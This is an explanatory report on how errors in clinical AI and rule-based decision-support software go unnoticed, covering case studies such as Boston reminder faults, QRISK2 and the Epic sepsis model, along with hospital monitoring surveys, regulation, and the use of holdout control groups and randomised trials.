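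The plan required the researchers to show that the new version met the same targets as the old one, including a sensitivity above 30%, and was no more than ten points worse, but not that it was better. Almost all of the patients had had lung tissue surgically removed, so the researchers could also see what both versions missed. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version found only 11.8% of cases, so the update made no progress on mild disease. The tissue results don't show how many of those cases any program could have found from a scan.

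The Moscow mammography system improved much more. It was one of 52 AI models that the city has tested since 2020 to choose the best from competing vendors. A model passed the 100-mammogram test only if its chance of ranking a diseased case above a healthy one was at least 81%, the lower end of the range researchers had estimated for radiologists. If it failed, the testers advised the developer to update it and try again. Over the testing period, the mammography system raised this chance from 73% to 91%, its sensitivity from 62% to 85% and its specificity from 84% to 93%.

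Some of that gain may not carry over to patients. The developer could have fitted the system to the 100 mammograms if it faced the same ones each time. Scores can also rise for other reasons while clinical performance stays flat, for instance when AI judges do the scoring. On random samples from routine screening, an expert radiologist's rating of the system's output rose less, from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100. Some of the paper's authors worked for the developer. Vasilev and colleagues also had no similar system that went without outside testing, so ordinary development may account for part of the improvement. But the radiologists' results gave the testers a reason to reject the first version. If they had compared the system only with its own past, 73% would have been the baseline, and a later version that stayed at 73% would have passed.

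## Who has found the errors in systems already in use, and who is required to look?

Some of the longest-lasting failures on record involve software much simpler than a learning system. Hospitals have long used programs that follow written rules to remind physicians to order a test or warn them about a drug. An engineer can work out exactly what such a program should have done for any patient, yet hospitals ran some of these programs for years without noticing that part of them had stopped working. Errors in a machine-learning model should be harder to establish, because nobody can work out exactly what it should have done.

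### Alerts that flooded in and alerts that stopped

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an investigation of four faults in the reminder system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two of them sent physicians many unwanted alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. In one case, a software upgrade made the system issue 1.24 million reminders in a few days, instead of the normal number of about 381,000. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test.

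In the other case, after a server restarted, a drug classification service stopped listing any drug as an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin. The system then advised physicians to prescribe an antiplatelet drug to heart patients who were already taking one. It issued about 94,000 of these alerts in 19 days instead of 25,000. Users could see that the advice was wrong, but the technical teams needed almost all of the 19 days to find the cause.

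The remaining faults stopped alerts from appearing. The hospital's system reminded physicians to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and the reminder appeared only after a year of treatment, so the change had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, while one of the researchers was demonstrating the system, the reminder failed to appear for test patients who should have triggered it. By then the system had failed to show about 9,800 reminders.

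That accident led the team to plot the daily count of all 201 active alerts. One of them, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, had stopped in 2009 and returned in 2011. Someone had apparently added two conditions to the rule by mistake, one for the patient's sex and one for smoking status, and left both blank, so no child could meet them. Over 850 days the system failed to issue about 177,000 reminders. The number of children affected was probably much lower, because the same reminder could appear several times for one child.

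The reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds kept working throughout. A physician who saw many small children could therefore have compared age groups, but she had to notice that the reminders were missing for one of them. Somebody removed the faulty conditions in 2011 without recording why, so it isn't clear whether anyone had recognised the problem.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of clinical software at American hospitals. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, nine from ongoing testing and six from reports on the system's performance. The sample was small and unrepresentative. The survey also covers only malfunctions that somebody found, so it doesn't measure how many malfunctions users missed.

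Physicians sometimes notice a fault without the right people hearing about it. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes a collection of 68 alert malfunctions from American institutions, most often discovered through user reports. A student researcher found five by chance while reading the reasons physicians had typed for overriding alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then systematically searched the override comments for every rule that had at least ten, and found malfunctions in 26% of all the rules active in the system. This is good evidence that physicians notice bad alerts. The 26% is a minimum, partly because physicians cannot leave override comments on an alert that never appears.

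*WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?* (Prictor, 2022) recounts how researchers discovered missing warnings in software that Korea's largest acute care hospital had introduced to block excessive doses of high-risk drugs. While studying the software's effects, they found nine orders above the maximum dose made after its introduction. They re-examined the program, corrected an error, and saw no more such orders. They could detect the problem because they could check every order against a known maximum dose.

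### A risk score that was wrong for seven years

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and English general practitioners use it to decide whom to offer statins. The software company TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the calculator was missing some diagnostic codes and also had errors in how its codes were translated into SystmOne's. It therefore used an incomplete or incorrect medical history for some patients.

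TPP identified the fault in April 2016, but scores going back to 2009 may have been wrong. The fault affected between 260,000 and 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that the errors had raised some scores and lowered others, and judged the overall risk to patients to be low.

Throughout those seven years, physicians could have checked the scores against correct ones. Geddes, in *QRISK2 review process*, a letter to practices from NHS England, notes that the online version of QRISK2 worked properly, as did the SystmOne version if the physician cleared the form and typed in the history by hand. A GP who compared either result with the score from the pre-filled form could have seen a difference. But few people recalculate a number that looks plausible, and most of the errors were small. Outcomes didn't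 help either, because the score covers ten years and even the first affected patients had not reached the end of that period when TPP found the fault.

Correcting the scores was also harder than finding the fault, because some patients had acted on them. If a patient had started statins after a score above 10% and the corrected score was below 10%, the drug might have lowered the score by reducing their cholesterol. Geddes's letter includes advice to tell such patients that nobody knew what their untreated score would be. They could stay on the drug, or stop it and have their risk measured again each year.

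### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is closer to the systems Froomkin and colleagues had in mind, because Epic Systems fitted it to data from past patients. The company, whose record software many American hospitals use, released the model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model's alerts because false alerts surged as Covid-19 changed the hospital's mix of patients. A separate study, published in 2021 by researchers at the same university, counted the cases the model missed by comparing its scores with the records of about 38,000 hospital stays from before the pandemic. The model had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it had raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

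*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in independent tests at other hospitals, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it anywhere from 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83%. Good results at one hospital were therefore weak evidence that the model would work at another. Part of the problem may have been that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Physicians order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected what physicians already suspected.

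Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Staff received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, and the old one 65% to 84%. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

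The comparison may slightly favour the new version. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. The new version's alerts could prompt those orders, while the old version calculated its scores without alerting anyone. But the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years at all four health systems, so this effect was probably small compared with the difference in performance between the versions.

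In August 2025, almost three years after the new version came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one. They may have had practical reasons, such as the work of adapting the new version to their own records. But this looks like stalled improvement, and only results from the new version revealed it.

Even the new version needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. With a threshold of 37, the first system would have missed more than 40% of its cases, and its physicians would mainly have noticed fewer interruptions. With a threshold of 14, the second would have caught more cases but raised many more false alarms.

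### When the system predicts the wrong thing

Sometimes a system predicts its target well, but the target is the wrong one. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in the journal Science on a widely used program that selected patients for extra help with complex health needs. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores.

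The researchers found the racial disparity by comparing the scores with separate measures of illness in the patients' records. A hospital that checked the scores only against later costs would have found little wrong. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

| System | Fault | How long it lasted | Who found it | Comparison |
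|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston reminders after an upgrade | Hundreds of thousands of unwanted alerts | A few days | Users | What the physician knew about the patient |
| Boston antiplatelet alert | Advice to prescribe a drug that patients already took | 19 days | Users | The patient's drug list |
| Boston amiodarone alert | Missing reminders | Over three years | A researcher, by accident | Test patients with a known right answer |
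| Boston lead-test alert | Missing reminders | 850 days | Researchers, afterwards | The same alert's count in other periods |
| Korean dose limits | Missing warnings | Part of a study period | Researchers | The known maximum dose |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Scores too high or too low | Up to seven years | The software company | Not published, but a correct version was online |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | Missed cases, false alarms and poor calibration | From 2018, with some hospitals still using it in 2025 | Hospital staff noticed false alarms, and researchers counted the misses | Diagnoses by standard criteria, and later version 2 |
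| Program for complex health needs | Underestimated Black patients' needs | Not established | Researchers | Separate measures of illness |

The failures that staff noticed were mostly visible false alarms, which agrees with the experiments on omissions. None of the accounts describes a physician reporting that a warning had failed to appear. But the table includes only failures that somebody found and published, often at institutions with their own researchers, and missing warnings are more likely than floods of alerts to go undetected.

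### Four unchanged models over two years

The failures in the table came from identifiable mistakes by the people who built or maintained the software. A model can also deteriorate when nobody changes it. Kopanitsa followed four deployed systems at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months, and the models, their inputs and their alert thresholds stayed the same throughout. The table gives each measure before deployment, in the first six months of use and after that.

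| System's prediction | Delay before the outcome is on record | Calibration slope | Chance of ranking patients correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 82%, 81%, 78% |
| Sepsis within 6–12 hours | 3–14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 80%, 79%, 75% |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 84%, 83%, 82% |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a CT or MRI scan | 7–30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 86%, 83%, 79% |

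A slope below 1 generally means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. On average, the slope fell by 0.08 in the first three months, while the chance of ranking patients correctly fell by only one percentage point. A hospital that tracked only ranking would have noticed the problem late, especially for the intensive care and sepsis models. However, the scan-based model's ranking accuracy fell by three points in the first six months and seven points in all, so no single measure would have been the best warning for all four models.

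Kopanitsa then looked for signals that a hospital could see before the outcomes arrived. The most consistent was the share of expected inputs that were missing when the model made its prediction. In the intensive care and sepsis models, these were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42 across the four systems, where 0 would mean no association. Late-arriving data showed a similar pattern in three of the four. Changes in patient demographics, which many hospitals would probably suspect first, had coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06, none distinguishable from zero.

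Kopanitsa also had records of how staff responded to alerts from the intensive care and sepsis models, including whether they acknowledged or overrode them. These responses were barely associated with calibration, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.06 that could easily be due to chance. If physicians had sensed that the percentages were becoming less accurate, they might have overridden more alerts. But overrides are a crude measure of distrust, because a physician can doubt a score without recording it.

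The evidence on early signals is suggestive but limited. Four systems followed for up to two years give fewer than 100 monthly observations, and two things that both worsen over time tend to look related. The missing inputs rose before or alongside the decline in calibration, so they didn't always provide early warning. Staff may also have prevented some of the predicted events, and Kopanitsa suggests watching the inputs partly because treatment is less likely to distort them. But a model can be wrong even when its inputs are complete and on time, since the QRISK2 calculator could have had every field filled and still used the wrong codes.

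Kopanitsa's study excluded any system whose developers had retrained it or changed its alert threshold during the period, so a model would not have qualified if a hospital had noticed its decline and repaired it. The four systems therefore show that deterioration can continue for two years without a correction to the model, but not how often hospitals catch it.

Not every system declines this way. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a Covid-19 diagnostic system whose ranking ability stayed at about 70% over 19 weeks, moving between 66% and 74%, though the period was short and the accuracy modest.

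### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report checking at least some of them. A national survey by the American Hospital Association asked about evaluations that used data from the hospital or its health system. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found from this survey that 70.7% of hospitals with such models reported evaluating the accuracy of all or most of them in 2024, up from 62.6% in 2023. The share that reported evaluating all or most of them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

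In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites this figure as the share that monitor at all, but that share was 79%, since about another 20% monitored a few of their models. Almost all the rest answered that they didn't know. When asked about accuracy, 15% of hospitals gave the same answer.

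The respondents were usually chief information officers or others who knew their hospital's technology well, so "don't know" is a worrying answer. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who made a model would have trouble learning that a newer version exists.

The survey probably overstates how many hospitals could detect a failure. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what proportion of models each hospital had evaluated for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after launch. It did not ask what the hospital had compared the models with. A hospital could count a sepsis model as evaluated if it had compared the model's scores with diagnoses that those scores had helped to produce,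 or if it had counted alerts each month. A monthly count would show that alerts had suddenly stopped, as they did in Boston, but not that a model had missed two-thirds of cases from its first day.

Hospitals keep adding systems that need checking. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report from the 2025 survey that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images. About three-quarters of those used only tools that did not come from the supplier of their patient-record system. Generative AI was used by 32% of hospitals in 2024 and 77% in 2025, mostly to write up consultations. No routine outcome would show that a consultation note is missing a detail, so someone has to compare the note with what the patient said.

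### What the rules require

Hospitals and AI makers get plenty of advice to monitor their systems. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of 19 governance frameworks, found that 16 emphasised maintenance and monitoring. Binding requirements to monitor are less common, and most can be met without a comparison group.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies heavily on human oversight. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and overrule the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Makers must also state a system's accuracy and collect data on its performance for as long as it is in use. A maker would need some reference standard to check the stated accuracy, but the Act doesn't require results from patients or readers the system has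 not influenced.

AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body count as high-risk. Under the Act as passed, these duties apply to them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

The EU's medical device rules, which have applied since 2021, already require makers to gather evidence on how their devices perform in use. They include one comparison, between the number of incidents reported and the number expected. A maker must report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious individually but could together change the balance of benefit and risk. The comparison depends on somebody recognising and reporting each incident, so a steady rate of unnoticed misses would not count as an increase.

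American reporting rules have the same weakness. Makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Somebody therefore has to suspect the device before the duty to report applies. If a system clears a patient with cancer and the physician agrees, the later diagnosis may look like the ordinary course of the disease.

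In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, but the request does not require anyone to measure it. The agency's recommendation to test a device against its earlier versions applies only when the maker changes the device, so it would not have led anyone to retest models like Kopanitsa's, which deteriorated without being changed.

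Accreditors could reach hospitals more directly, because their inspectors already visit them. In guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advised hospitals to test AI tools locally, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially. Local testing requires a comparison, at least with a reference standard. But the guidance is voluntary, and hospitals don't lose their accreditation for ignoring it.

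Where no rule requires a comparison, the duty to catch errors tends to fall on the physician. Prictor examined how Australian law would treat a hypothetical case in which a patient died after a clinician followed faulty software. She concluded that regulation and legal risk still centre on the clinician's duty to intercept bad recommendations, and she thinks a court would probably find the clinician in breach for relying on the software without checking. Expecting a check is reasonable in her case, because the clinician could have read the patient's drug list and seen that the new prescription duplicated an old one. It is much less reasonable to expect a GP to notice that a ten-year risk displayed as 9% should be 11%.

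## Can some patients be left without the system as a control group?

The most direct way to get a comparison is to treat some patients without the system. Froomkin and colleagues considered this in 2019 and thought it was probably a "non-starter". If the system is better than physicians, patients in the control group get worse care. They also couldn't see how to decide how large the group should be or how long to keep it. They wrote that most systems have no obvious point after which a hospital could assume that no new problems will appear.

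The statisticians Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues have since answered part of this. They point out that the score won't stay accurate without a control group, or holdout set. It goes out of date as patients and practice change, and retraining it on patients whose treatment it has influenced makes it underestimate their risk. A holdout set limits the harm to the patients in it, while going without one may give every patient a worse score.

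Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They add that a hospital can leave a score unchanged, update it with a holdout set or update it without one, and that each choice violates some ethical principle. An objection to holdout sets is therefore incomplete without a comparison to the harm from the alternatives.

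Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues support their case with a proof about excess harm, the harm beyond what would remain with a perfectly accurate score. If a score serves N patients a year, the excess harm from never updating it, or from retraining it on the patients it serves, grows at least in proportion to N. With a well-chosen holdout set and frequent updates, it grows in proportion to N to the power of ⅔, so 1,000 times as many patients means 100 times the excess harm instead of at least 1,000 times. The proof assumes that risks drift unpredictably, that a more accurate score helps patients more, and that nobody can work out from the records what physicians did because of the score. A hospital might manage without a holdout set if it recorded its physicians' reasons in enough detail, but few hospitals could record that much.

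### How a holdout set works

The method has four steps.

1. The developer fits a score to records from before anybody used it, and physicians start using the score.
2. Some time before the next update, the hospital chooses patients at random for the holdout set. Their physicians get no score and provide usual care, with all the same treatments available.
3. Once the hospital knows these patients' outcomes, the developer fits a new score to their records alone.
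4. Physicians use the new score for everybody outside the next holdout set, and the cycle repeats at each update.

This partly answers the objection about duration. As long as the hospital keeps updating the score, it will need holdout sets, but each is needed only for a limited period before an update and can be made up of different patients.

A hospital can use a holdout set to retrain the score, measure its benefit, or find its errors. Retraining requires only the holdout patients' characteristics and outcomes. To measure the benefit, the hospital compares their outcomes with those of other patients. Chislett and colleagues explain that if the hospital chose the holdout patients at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the use of the score, and so depends on whether physicians looked at it and whether the treatment worked.

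To find errors, the hospital also needs to know what the system would have predicted for each holdout patient. Haidar-Wehbe's method doesn't provide this, because nobody calculates a score for these patients. The hospital would have to run the system on them without showing physicians the predictions. It could then compare the predictions with outcomes they can't have affected.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital randomly divides 2,000 patients into two groups of 1,000 and shows physicians the risk score in only one group. In each group, the system estimates a 40% risk for 500 patients and a 10% risk for the other 500. The 40% estimate is correct, but the patients scored at 10% actually have a 20% risk. Physicians who see a score of 40% give a treatment that halves the risk.

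| Predicted risk | Events predicted per group | Events when physicians see the score | Events in the holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 10% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 200 | 300 |

When physicians see the score, both predictions look wrong by a factor of two, and the hospital can't tell which gap is an error and which comes from successful treatment. In the holdout set, the 40% prediction is correct and the 10% prediction is clearly too low. Without silent running, the hospital would know only that the holdout set had 300 events and the other group 200. Those totals would show that using the score prevents events, but not that the score underestimates the risk for half the patients.

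Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested a model that predicts blood clots in hospitalized children in a similar trial, called CLOT. TechTarget reports that the trial included 17,000 patients over 15 months and that the model generated scores for both the study and control groups. According to VUMC News' *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023), the model identified high-risk patients accurately, but outcomes were no better than in the control group. Physicians accepted the advice to start blood thinners less than 26% of the time because they feared a major bleed. Someone who saw only the outcomes might have blamed the model's predictions.

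Running the system silently on holdout patients doesn't show which of them have the disease. To count missed diagnoses, the hospital still has to follow up all of them or test a random sample of those the system cleared.

### How large the group has to be

Froomkin and colleagues' objection about size now has a mathematical answer, at least for retraining. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work it out for the pre-eclampsia score. They choose the holdout size n that minimises the expected number of women who develop the condition:

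expected cases = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the total number of women, k₁ is the share who develop pre-eclampsia under usual care, and k₂(n) is the share who develop it when physicians use a score fitted to n holdout patients. A larger holdout set leaves more women without a score but makes the next score more accurate for everyone else.

The researchers imagine a population of 5 million people with about 80,000 new pregnancies a year, and a developer who refits the score every five years, or after about 400,000 pregnancies. They estimate that the best holdout set has 10,271 women (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), about 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size matters little within this range. The researchers advise choosing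 a set that is slightly too large, because cases can rise faster when the set is too small.

These figures also give a rough estimate of what the holdout women lose. The paper gives the rate of pre-eclampsia under usual care as about 2.2%. At that rate, about 226 of the 10,271 women would develop it, 17 more than if their physicians had used the score. Across all 400,000 women, there would be about 630 fewer cases than if nobody had a score. Elsewhere the paper gives the rate under usual care as 2.35%, which would roughly double both differences.

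The calculation assumes that physicians give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk and to nobody else, and that the only harm that counts is a case of pre-eclampsia. The estimate for usual care comes from a study of 8,775 women, 239 of whom developed the condition. The researchers had no access to the data behind the original score, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves as the holdout set grows. They say aspirin lowers a woman's risk to 63% of what it was, but their formula uses 37%. The calculation demonstrates the method well, but a health service would need its own data to choose the size of its holdout set.

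A small population has to leave out a larger share of its patients. If the score's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of the holdout set, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. With 4,000 pregnancies instead of 400,000, the holdout set would shrink only tenfold, to about 1,000 women, and its share of the total would rise from 2.6% to about a quarter. A national health service could probably accept leaving out 2.6%, but a single hospital would find it much harder to justify leaving out a quarter.

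Measuring a diagnostic system's benefit takes a different calculation. Suppose that physicians with the system find 90% of patients with a disease and physicians without it find 80%. Telling a measured 80% from a fixed, promised 90% took 69 patients with the disease. Here the hospital has to measure both rates, so chance affects both. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients with the disease in each group is:

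n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 155

If 1% of patients have the disease, a test that can show only whether the system helps physicians needs about 15,500 patients in each group. A test that could also show whether the system makes physicians perform worse needs about 19,700 patients in each group, including about 197 with the disease.

The control group can be much smaller than the group with the system. If hundreds of thousands of patients have the system, chance hardly affects their result, and the one-directional test needs a control group of only about 10,000 patients, including about 100 with the disease. A control group of that size could show whether the system helps overall, but it would reveal little about an error confined to a small minority. If one in ten patients with the disease also had asthma, the control group would contain about ten such patients.

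### Whom a hospital may leave out

Researchers usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which kind of care is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout set can't rely on this justification for long, because there is no equipoise once a score has proved helpful, and no reason to use a score that makes no difference. They instead justify a holdout set by its purpose, which is to keep the score accurate for the population.

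That argument assumes hospitals know whether the score helps, and they often don't, as with the Epic Sepsis Model. The uncertainty can last for years after launch, and it can return after a good trial if the patients or the software change.

Chislett and colleagues nevertheless give that model as an example where a holdout set would be unacceptable. Sepsis is an immediate danger, the patients are already in hospital and often can't give proper consent, and a missed warning could kill them. They contrast the model with SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. General practitioners treat the score as one consideration among many, so any harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow to develop. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly suggest that tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections would be suitable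 for holdout sets.

Withholding a sepsis warning is hard to justify if the warning works. If nobody has shown that it does, patients without it may be no worse off, and a trial before adoption would be easier to defend than giving everybody an untested warning. Chislett and colleagues recognise a difficulty that remains once a warning has proved useful. The more dangerous it is to go without a score, the more harm an inaccurate score will do, so the danger that makes a holdout set hard to accept also strengthens the case for having one.

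Consent is also difficult. UK law doesn't necessarily require a patient's consent before a developer trains a model on her records, and physicians don't need her consent to use a model in her care. But withholding a score benefits other people at a possible cost to her, and Chislett and colleagues think this may require consent on ethical grounds. Asking for consent would probably make the sample unrepresentative, because some kinds of people would agree more often than others.

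| How the hospital selects the holdout set | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patients at random | It represents the whole population, and no group carries an unfair share of the risk | Patients have not consented, and one physician's patients get different care |
| Whole hospitals or areas at random | Everyone in one place gets the same care | Patients have not consented, care depends on where they live, and a few unusual hospitals can distort the result |
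| Volunteers | Patients know the risk and can withdraw | Volunteers differ from other patients, and there may be too few of them |

Selecting whole hospitals can also keep the system from indirectly affecting holdout patients. A physician who sees scores for most of her patients may learn what produces a high score and apply that knowledge to the holdout patients, who would then no longer show what happens without the system. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest preventing this by having each physician treat only patients with scores or only patients without them.

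Chislett and colleagues think it may be defensible to randomly select patients for a holdout set, the group left without the system, without their consent if the predicted outcome poses no immediate serious harm and the patients aren't in a vulnerable state. They don't think consent makes a dangerous holdout set acceptable. They also warn that patients who don't know about a score can't ask for it, and that a holdout set without consent could damage trust in the health service.

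### What controlled comparisons have found

Breast screening is well suited to a controlled trial because women screened without AI still get a high standard of care. In MASAI, the Swedish trial that compared screening with and without AI support, two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. The analysis included 53,043 women screened with AI support and 52,872 screened without it, according to *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* in The ASCO Post.

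AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that, in the first results, AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers they detected by 29%, without more false alarms. But these results couldn't show how many cancers each group had missed.

In the 2026 follow-up, Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which surface after a clear screening result. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly did so. The interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

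Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. The published rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with about 260 and 93 without it. Screening with AI support found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer surfaced later. The two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones probably had counterparts in the control group that didn't cause symptoms during follow-up. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up of both groups could help to distinguish these possibilities. Results from the AI group alone would have looked like a large success.

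A trial in Nairobi, Kenya, tested AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. But when the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

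*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 clinics. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care, and the researchers assigned 103 of them to work with or without the tool. The 9,691 patients gave written consent and didn't know which group their officer was in. A panel of family physicians judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. The panel found that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

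After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although before adjustment a slightly higher share of patients had treatment failures with AI. Adjustment is reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with the busiest supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. But a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit.

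The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, roughly 14 times as many as took part. If a trial with nearly 10,000 patients was too small to show whether a tool helps them, a clinic has little chance of finding out from its own records.

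The control group was more informative about the quality of documented care. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it. The experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They found those errors by reading the advice, which didn't require a control group. The researchers had switched the tool off in the control group, so the trial didn't record what it would have advised for those patients, whose care it couldn't have influenced.

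The groups weren't perfectly separated. A software error briefly gave the tool to some officers in the control group, and officers in the same clinic could discuss cases. Both would tend to make the groups look more alike, which could hide part of any benefit.

### One trial or a continuing control group

A trial before adoption has the strongest claim to equipoise, but it lasts only a limited time. It can show that a system helped a particular group of patients when physicians used a particular version. By the time the results appear, the patients, the physicians and the version may all have changed. MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0, so the trial can't directly show how a later version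 performs.

Language models change even faster. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its results came out a year later. Agweyu and colleagues call the results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. They may be right, but a newer model could also make different mistakes, or physicians might trust it more and check it less carefully.

A trial that ended before launch would also have missed the decline in the four unchanged models that Kopanitsa followed. Continuing to run the models on a small group of patients, with the predictions hidden from their physicians, could have shown whether the predictions had really become less accurate or whether treatment was preventing the predicted events.

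Comparison with a continuing control group can hide a decline in the system if physicians also get worse at working without it. Suppose that physicians find 90% of cases with the system and 80% without it. Five years later, the system has deteriorated and physicians find 85% of cases with it, but they have lost practice and find only 70% without it. The system's advantage has grown from 10 to 15 percentage points, although care has become worse in both groups. The hospital has to track each group's results as well as the difference between them.

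The control group also might not reveal stalled improvement. If the system finds 80% of cases, unaided physicians find 70%, and a new method could find 90%, the comparison will show every year that the system outperforms unaided physicians. The hospital would have to give some patients the new method to discover that it finds 10 percentage points more than the system.

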